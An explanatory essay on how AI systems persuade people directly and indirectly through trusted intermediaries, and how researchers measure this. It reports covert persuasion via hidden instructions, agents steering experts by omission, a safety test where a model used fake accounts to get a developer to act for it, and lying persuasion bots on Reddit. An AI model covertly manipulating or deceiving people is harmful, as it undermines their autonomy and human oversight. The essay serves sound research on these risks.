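# How AI Persuasion Could Work Through Trusted People, and How to Measure It

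## Direct and indirect persuasion by AI

AI persuasion happens when an AI system changes what a person believes or does. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers have mainly studied the person who talks to the model or reads its text. But people get many of their opinions from each other, so a view that starts in a conversation with a model can reach someone who has never used one.

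Suppose a town is about to vote on banning wood-burning stoves, and an undecided resident asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot argues for the ban, giving her figures on smoke and childhood asthma and answering her worry about heating bills. After ten minutes she is mildly in favour.

Suppose instead that the resident never asks the model, but her doctor does, because the health board wants his opinion and he would like help with the studies. The same model summarises the evidence for him and presents the case for the ban somewhat more fully than the case against it. He finds the summary sensible and writes to the board in favour of the ban. Some weeks later, the resident brings in her son with a cough and asks the doctor what he thinks about the vote. He says he would support the ban, and she goes home mildly in favour of it.

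The first story shows direct persuasion, a change in the views or actions of the person who talks to the AI or reads its message. The second shows indirect persuasion, a change in someone who never encountered the AI's message, caused by a person who did. The doctor is the intermediary, the person who takes up a view from an AI and passes it on, knowingly or not, and the resident who hears it from him is the listener. In both stories the model has a lean, meaning one of several defensible options that it favours or has been assigned to favour.

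The line between direct and indirect persuasion is somewhat blurred. If the doctor prints the chatbot's summary and gives it to the resident, the persuasion is direct, because the resident reads the AI's own message. If the doctor writes a letter to the local paper and has the model polish it, the persuasion is somewhere in between. That case matters because models' edits are not always neutral. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that models from several popular families, when asked to edit human-written texts, shifted them towards certain positions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

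Evidence on direct persuasion is plentiful. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. No comparable evidence exists for indirect persuasion, such as when an AI influences patients through their doctor.

### The five links

For the model's lean to reach the resident through her doctor, and then to travel beyond her, several things have to happen in order.

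1. Contact with the intermediary. The doctor has to use the model, and on this subject.
2. Adoption. He takes up the view, or at least acts on it.
3. Passing on. He repeats it to somebody, usually in his own words, and may drop, soften or sharpen parts of it on the way.
4. The listener's response. The resident moves, or she doesn't. Much may depend on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a messenger to be.
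5. Further spread. She tells her neighbours. If the doctor is an opinion leader, a person whose views on some subject others around him regularly follow, many more people may hear it from him too, as the two-step flow theory of mass communication would lead one to expect.

In indirect persuasion, the losses at each step multiply. If eight doctors encounter an AI's slant, half of them adopt it, half of those mention it to one patient each, and half of those patients shift their views at all, then one patient has been persuaded. Doctors see more than one patient, though, so any comparison of direct and indirect persuasion has to weigh the number of patients each doctor sees against these losses.

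Most studies examine a single link in the chain from an AI through an intermediary to a listener. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news item about a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, reports that physicians adopted AI-generated recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or from a human specialist. This finding concerns the adoption of clinical advice, not political views, and it doesn't show what the physicians would later tell a patient or whether the patient would listen. No known experiment follows a view through the whole chain, so any claim about the whole chain is an inference from evidence about its parts.

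### Who or what chooses the route

The doctor's conversation with the model could have come about in several ways. The AI may have been working towards a yes vote and chosen to persuade the doctor because voters listen to him. A human operator may have chosen to reach voters through doctors, for example a campaign group that set up an AI service to brief local physicians. Or nobody may have chosen this route, and the influence on the resident is a by-product of many trusted people using the same model for their own purposes.

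Indirect persuasion requires an AI to have a goal only when the AI chooses that route itself. The goal must extend to people outside the conversation, and the AI also needs some idea of who listens to whom. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) treats this kind of ability as central to many of the earliest ways AI systems could take control from humans. In one of its examples, generals each come to believe that all the others support a coup. There is a little evidence that models will try to use people as instruments. Semafor reported that in a safety test, an Anthropic model with a hacking task used fake accounts to urge a human developer to act for it. Getting someone to carry out an action is still different from getting a doctor to convince his patients.

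Operators already have motives to influence people through intermediaries, and AI makes the labour cheaper. Drug companies, for example, have sent representatives to doctors for generations, and a model can now do part of the representative's job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) concludes that AI gives human actors "a surfeit of skilled advocacy". It says this could concentrate influence among those who already have power or have the opposite effect, depending largely on who gets access to the most persuasive systems. Its experiments tested conversations with the targets themselves, so applying its conclusions to doctors and journalists as go-betweens is an extension, though a natural one.

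The by-product is the least dramatic of these possibilities and perhaps the most likely to be happening already. If fifty doctors in a town each have their own quirks, the effects on their advice partly cancel out. If all fifty consult one model with one lean, their advice can shift in the same direction, even though no one intended it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models a related idea mathematically. It places an AI system between the users of a social network, where the system alters the opinions they express and perceive, and works out where opinion settles. In the equations, and in simulations on data from real networks, the network could amplify the AI's bias and move collective opinion in its direction. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but real people may be harder to sway than the simulated users.

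These origins can look alike from outside. Linch distinguishes strategic persuasion, such as a deliberate lie, from "metastrategic" persuasion, in which the process that shaped the system has given it a persuasive disposition and the system need not plan anything. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, is an example of metastrategic persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) goes further and leaves inner goals out of its definition. By that test, an AI manipulates someone when its behaviour looks like a deliberate, hidden attempt to change them, whatever is going on inside it. The paper warns that systems may learn such behaviour without their designers intending it. So the fact that fifty doctors all favour the stove ban is not, by itself, evidence of a scheming model, a campaign group or an accident.

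### What the intermediary knows

Some intermediaries know that they speak for an AI, and some of them disclose it. If the doctor tells the resident that he asked an AI system for a second opinion, she has two sources to judge. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment, led by Penn State researchers, that offered 135 US adults an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. When a consulted AI system agreed with Dr. Alex, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The experiment offers some evidence of how listeners respond when an intermediary discloses an AI's involvement, although the intermediary here was a chatbot rather than a human doctor.

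Other intermediaries pass on a model's view as their own. The best evidence that this could happen among experts comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analysed a data set with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts did not know this. On the analytical decisions, they chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

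The analysts knew they were working with an AI, so "unknowing" applies at most to how much it had decided. Many of them seem to have missed this or left it out, since more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the same trial, contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The trial is evidence about adoption, though it cannot separate analysts who were convinced from those who just went along. It offers only a hint about whether experts pass on what they adopt, because the analysts explained themselves to researchers and not to a client or a voter.

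People can easily mistake this kind of influence for help. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites earlier work in which biased writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards, and user research in which people took some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary assistance. A doctor who made the same mistake would not know there was any influence to disclose to a patient.

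Some intermediaries are paid to speak. An influencer can read out a script without adopting its views, and so may convince followers of something the AI never convinced the influencer of. Linch excludes crude financial inducement from the definition of persuasion, so paying the influencer doesn't count as persuading them. But if an AI wrote the script, it has still indirectly persuaded the followers who change their minds. The influencer may or may not know who or what wrote it.

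Neither direct nor indirect persuasion requires manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful kind, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence and succeeds only if that evidence survives scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's aims.

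A chain can mix the two. The model may mislead the doctor by leaving out half the studies, and the doctor may then reason honestly with his patient from the studies he was shown. The by-product doesn't fit these definitions well, because it isn't directed at the listener. It counts as persuasion only in the wider sense of a change that an AI caused.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

An AI has changed the resident's mind if her view now differs from the view she would have held without it. Nobody can observe both views, so researchers use randomised experiments. They randomly assign participants either to the treatment, here a conversation with an AI, or to a control group that does not receive it, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. The difference between the groups' averages at the end estimates the effect of the treatment.

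The effect a study measures depends on what its control group does. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, who first marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a model that argued for one side, over at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards. Everyone then recorded a final position. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what conversation adds beyond slanted reading, not its effect on someone who has read nothing. For the stove ban, a suitable control group would be patients whose doctors had not used the model.

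When researchers measure attitudes on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support), they report effects in points. If the control group ends at an average of 50 and the treated group at 58, the effect is 8 points. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone votes yes, they use percentage points. A rise in the yes vote from 40% to 44% is an increase of 4 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the relative increase of 10%. A shift on the attitude scale doesn't translate directly into votes, since people can move from 60 to 68 and still vote the same way.

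In the coin-flip trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts picked an option when the agent leaned towards it with how often they picked it when the agent leaned the other way. Analysts followed the lean 86% of the time, so on average they picked an option in 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and in 14% when it favoured the other. The reported effect is the difference, 72 percentage points. It compares two opposite leans, so it doesn't measure how much the agent changed what analysts would have chosen without it.

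To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 8 points is 8/25, or 0.32 standard deviations. But the result depends on how much people's answers vary as well as how far they move. Among people who already largely agree with each other, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same 8-point effect is 0.8 standard deviations.

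People's own reports are a poor guide to whether an AI has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance. Tailoring its messages to the participant's context strengthened its influence but did not change whether participants thought it trustworthy, competent or correct. The paper recommends measuring how far people move from an initial judgment instead. There is hardly any alternative for indirect persuasion, because the resident cannot report the influence of a chatbot that she does not know her doctor used.

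## How well AI persuades directly, and whom it reaches

In text conversations between strangers, current AI systems change minds more than skilled people do. The largest direct comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader without revealing which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

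The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They later gave 43 of these debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written in their place. Finally, they hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

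| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last column compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, and the other groups with the AI's average across all three experiments. The gain from coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers also did not find any individual who reliably beat the AI.

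The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which change removed the AI's lead.

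In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The money was real, but the amount at stake was small, and people may be harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

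Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

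Earlier work supports this. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) compared talking to a model with reading a 200-word persuasive message it wrote. The message moved people's views by 6 to 7 points, and conversation added another 3 to 4. About two fifths of one model's effect remained after a month. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to supply information worked best, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

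In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change support for candidates rather than policies. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that backed one of the leading candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the chatbots moved candidate ratings by an average of ten points in Canada and Poland, and by less in the United States. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, PsyPost reports, and the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

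### Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the chatbot, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups, or arms. The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

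- In the stealth arm, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of basic income. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and to keep it brief.
- In the control arm, participants used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- In the single-conversation arm, participants also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, in the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone else chatted about autumn at that point.

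The control and single-conversation arms had the same experience until the final chat, so comparing the stealth arm with both of them shows the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Comparing the single-conversation arm with the control arm after the chat shows what a conventional survey experiment would have found with similar people, the same topic and the same questions.

Participants' views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in the stealth arm and by 0.36, about ten times as much, in the arm that had a single open conversation. In a vote on a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by 1. That 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, and even the 0.034 shift only just passes the researchers' test for a real effect.

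Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked the subject because it touches on jobs, money and the effects of AI. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations in the stealth arm. After five weeks, two thirds of the users in that arm had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of the stealth arm still hadn't seen a mention. Other subjects would have given the chatbot fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform, and abortion in 0.04%.

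But the rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap between the stealth campaign and the open conversation. Assignment to the stealth arm raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among the people the campaign reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. The stealth conversations also contained less about basic income, typically 54 words each, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

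A smaller test in the same study found a larger effect. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to take either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topic and questions were different, so this result can't be strictly compared with the one on basic income, but it suggests that a concealed slant has considerably more effect on people who came to discuss the subject than on people who came for help with something else.

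An AI company that wanted larger effects would have to raise its cause more often or argue it at greater length, which would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to notice. Participants in the stealth arm were already somewhat more likely than the control arm to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their actual use during the experiment didn't measurably fall.

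Covert persuasion could have a larger effect than this experiment found. The researchers tested one topic, used a deliberately restrained prompt and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them wary. On the other hand, the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would get in everyday use.

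### Attention as the bottleneck

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change an opinion they already hold. An AI that persuades everyone it talks to will therefore have little influence if very few people talk to it.

People discuss politics with chatbots, but seldom in a way that invites persuasion about an election. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for US conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026. Nearly 6% involved politics or social issues in the broad sense, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The people who raise these subjects are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

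Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion outside experiments and found almost none. Such effects should be visible by now if AI persuasion worked as well there as it does in experiments. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far such campaigns spread. Many used the model to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

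The election result is weak evidence about persuasive conversation, because it involved AI-made advertisements, not conversations, and because many other things affect votes and make polls inaccurate. The influence operations are better evidence that mass-produced text doesn't attract an audience by itself, although the first OpenAI report covers much older models.

Tadepalli's most informative example is a campaign that had chatbots text voters, because it comes closest to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. But only 1.7% of the voters this campaign targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 texted. These figures measure how many people the chatbot engaged, not how many it persuaded.

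In at least one case, AI seems to have persuaded people outside a survey. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The experiment's ethics were poor, but its result fits the idea of an attention bottleneck fairly well, since everyone who posts there is already asking for counterarguments.

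Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. This estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion, which includes winning attention and building relationships. An AI that can't get people to listen is a mediocre persuader by that definition, even if it is excellent by the narrower one used in the experiments.

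### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost of getting voters' attention. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separate persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In their survey experiments, a chatbot did about as well at getting people to accept a message as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements did. They then spent money trying to get people to receive the message.

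In one attempt, an advertisement on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, fewer than one per hundred users. The researchers had found that a persuasive conversation still raised support by about five percentage points a month later. If these conversations worked equally well, showing the offer to 10,000 people would win about four votes, and showing it to 130 million, roughly half of all American adults, would win about 57,000.

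The chatbot cost $53 per persuaded voter with this offer, $74 with an unpaid invitation, and $48 through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. Video advertisements cost $100, but that figure assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, while the chatbot would keep its entire effect. Chen and colleagues took the 1% from the lowest answer among 12 experts they asked. With the median answer, 14%, advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot even if it kept its entire effect.

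A campaign can also buy only so many of the cheapest conversations. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

Models have improved since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A better model lowers the cost of each persuaded voter by winning over more of the people who talk to it. But it doesn't persuade the 99 in 100 who ignore the invitation, unless it also gets more of them to respond.

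### The case for borrowing an audience

Because people's attention is scarce, an AI or its operators have a reason to work through someone who already has an audience. The resident in the stove example would probably scroll past an offer to discuss air pollution with a chatbot. But she chose to ask her doctor about the vote, and she would have listened to the answer whether or not an AI had shaped it.

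The doctor may also be easier to reach than she is. He asked the model about wood-burning stoves, so it didn't have to slip the subject into a conversation about something else. This makes him more like the participants whom Velez and colleagues paid to discuss social media than those who occasionally read a sentence about basic income. The data analysts who followed their AI agent's lean were in a similar position, since they were working with it on the decisions the lean concerned. But some intermediaries will be harder to reach, and an AI trying to influence a doctor who never consults it faces the same bottleneck as before.

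None of this shows that AI can persuade people indirectly through someone they trust, and there are reasons to expect the effect to be weaker than direct persuasion. The AI's lead over human experts depended on long, rapid replies full of claims, and a doctor answering a question at the end of an appointment might pass on only one or two of them. The doctor may also have partly returned to his old view by the time a patient asks, since most of the effect of a conversation with an AI fades within months.

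His standing with the patient could make up for some of this. The human persuaders whom the AI beat in experiments were strangers to the people they were talking to, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cautions that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

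## How AI shapes the views of experts and advisers

A trusted person can lend credibility to an AI's view only after adopting it. In their coin-flip trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues tested whether experts adopt an AI's view. The subject was statistics, not politics, but like professional advisers, the participants studied a question for a client and recommended what to do.

### The farming cooperative

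The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service, which about 40% of its member farms had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth keeping. The board didn't say how to measure productivity.

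The farms chose whether to join, and those that did may have been better run to begin with, so an analyst couldn't simply compare them with the rest. An estimate required four decisions, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the two options for each. The last column of the table shows how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured, using figures from a longer Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

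| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The full membership | 81% |

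Difference-in-differences compares how much the farms that joined changed over time with how much the others changed. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts statistically for other differences between them. A competent analyst could defend either method. But each of the four choices could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 2%. The board would keep the service if the analyst used the first measure, but end it if the analyst used the second.

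The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, describes hidden instructions that assigned the agent a side on each decision. The agent was told to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to abandon it if the data clearly contradicted it. It therefore persuaded by omission, rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

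Combined, the four decisions give the overall figure of 86%. The corresponding effect is 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that expresses statistical uncertainty) of 60 to 83 points. Even an effect of 60 points would be very large.

Most of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to overcome, since it stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the decisions. In 38 cases, though, the analyst had already expressed a preference. Analysts in these cases changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement increased switching by 53 percentage points. 新智元 recounts that one of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against the plan on two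 decisions, and the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The researchers estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The usual threshold is fewer than 5 in 100, so it is unclear from this trial whether arguing for a recommendation had any effect. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The result was 23 percentage points, with a higher p-value of 0.110.

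But the agent could influence the recommendation without winning that last argument. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service just from which side the agent had favored in the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the 86%, but the result is easy to explain. The four decisions largely determined the estimate, and the board's threshold then left the analysts little to decide.

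### Reasons without a source

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, the analysts could no longer see their conversations with the agent. Still, 77% repeated its arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting the work doesn't explain this omission well.

Suppose an analyst gives the board the same explanation. A board member reads that yield per hectare is the better measure, along with a sensible reason, and takes this for the analyst's professional judgment. The explanation doesn't show that the agent supplied the reason, or that it would have supplied an equally sensible reason for the other measure if the coin had landed differently. KIberblick points out that checking the report for mistakes wouldn't help, because neither option is a mistake.

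The analyst's confidence wouldn't help the board tell whether the analyst had followed the agent, either. The researchers asked the analysts to rate their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. No analyst suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

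A cautious board might ask a second analyst to repeat the work. This would be a good check if the second analyst's agent had a different lean, as it often would in the trial. In ordinary use, both agents would probably have the same lean. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. About 55% of analysts would make the same four choices if the agent argued for its usual choices as effectively as for the assigned ones, and if following it on one decision were unrelated to following it on the others. If analysts picked at random, only one in 16 would make those choices. If two analysts agreed, the board might reasonably, but wrongly, treat their judgments as independent. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus among teams that use the same model.

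The trial can't show how often experts would hide an AI's contribution from a client. The analysts were answering researchers who knew they had used an agent, so mentioning it may have seemed unnecessary. No board or other reader received their explanations.

The trial has other limits. It had 50 participants, one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. They also had no real client, which may have made them less careful. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which guards against choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, but only after the first 17 participants had started. This weakens the safeguard, though flexibility in the analysis could not by itself produce an effect of 72 points.

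Experts would have good reasons to keep using such an agent even if they knew it influenced them. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with six of another 11 who did the task without AI. Those without it also took longer, typically 90 minutes instead of 65. These 11 had chosen to work without AI, so some of the difference may be due to the analysts themselves. If much of it is due to the agent, though, a client would be better served by the analysts who used it, and their reports would deserve more trust on everything except the choices the agent had influenced.

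### Writing assistants

An adviser can also pick up an AI's bias while writing. Email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence, and a writer who accepts a biased suggestion passes the AI's words on to readers under their own name. If the writer's opinion changes too, they can repeat the bias later in conversations where no AI is present.

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested a writing assistant that favoured one side of an argument about social media. Participants' texts and their answers to a later survey both moved towards that side. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and the researchers found a similar effect with a second topic. Naaman said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and that it feels like expressing one's own thoughts with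 some help.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who also worked with Jakesch and Naaman, led a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about societal issues while an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their text. The attitudes they expressed when questioned afterwards had moved towards the AI's position. The shift appeared across political topics and among participants of all political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

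The follow-up also tested whether the arguments alone could explain the effect, and found that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading prewritten arguments. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves when they accept the suggestions. Psychologists have long found that stating a position can change what a person thinks. On this account, a doctor who used such an assistant to draft a letter supporting the stove ban would partly be persuading himself.

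The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. If the result holds for professionals, an adviser could knowingly use a biased tool and still be influenced by it.

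These experiments measured attitudes on public issues, which are closer to ordinary opinion than the choices between statistical methods measured in the farming trial. But the researchers measured those attitudes right after the writing task. An intermediary may not meet the listener until weeks later, when the new attitude could be gone.

### How an adopted view can outlast the conversation

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how some views could last longer. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It starts from cognitive offloading, or using something outside the mind to save mental effort, as when someone stores a phone number instead of memorising it. In belief offloading, a person uses an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. Unlike a stored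 phone number, a belief guides what someone does and commits them to defending it.

They set three conditions. The first is uptake, where the person believes something at least partly because of what the AI produced. The second is formation, where the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is integration, where the belief lasts and continues to guide the person in other situations. Acting on a belief strengthens it and leads to further action, so formation helps bring about integration.

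The doctor in the stove example could go through all three. He favours the ban because of the way a model summarised the evidence. He then writes to the health board, which commits him to a position that colleagues may ask him to defend. When the resident asks about the vote some weeks later, he no longer needs to remember the summary, because he has his own position and a reason to stay consistent with his letter. Participants in persuasion experiments usually make no such commitment. They talk to a chatbot and mark a number on a scale, so these experiments may overstate how quickly an intermediary's view would fade, though nobody has tested this.

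The coin-flip trial gives unusually good evidence for uptake, because the coin could affect the analysts' choices only through the agent. The analysts also built an analysis on those choices. But the trial didn't follow them to their next project to see whether they still preferred yield per hectare. Analysts who had merely gone along with the agent would have little reason to argue for the same measure a month later.

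People can depend on an AI without noticing it. Guingrich and colleagues argue that someone can feel entirely independent while the AI's framing determines which considerations seem important. This is consistent with the finding that many analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If the AI turns out to be unreliable, such people can't easily revisit a belief it shaped, because they don't remember the belief as the AI's. A doctor who learns that his model gave slanted summaries might stop using it but still support the ban.

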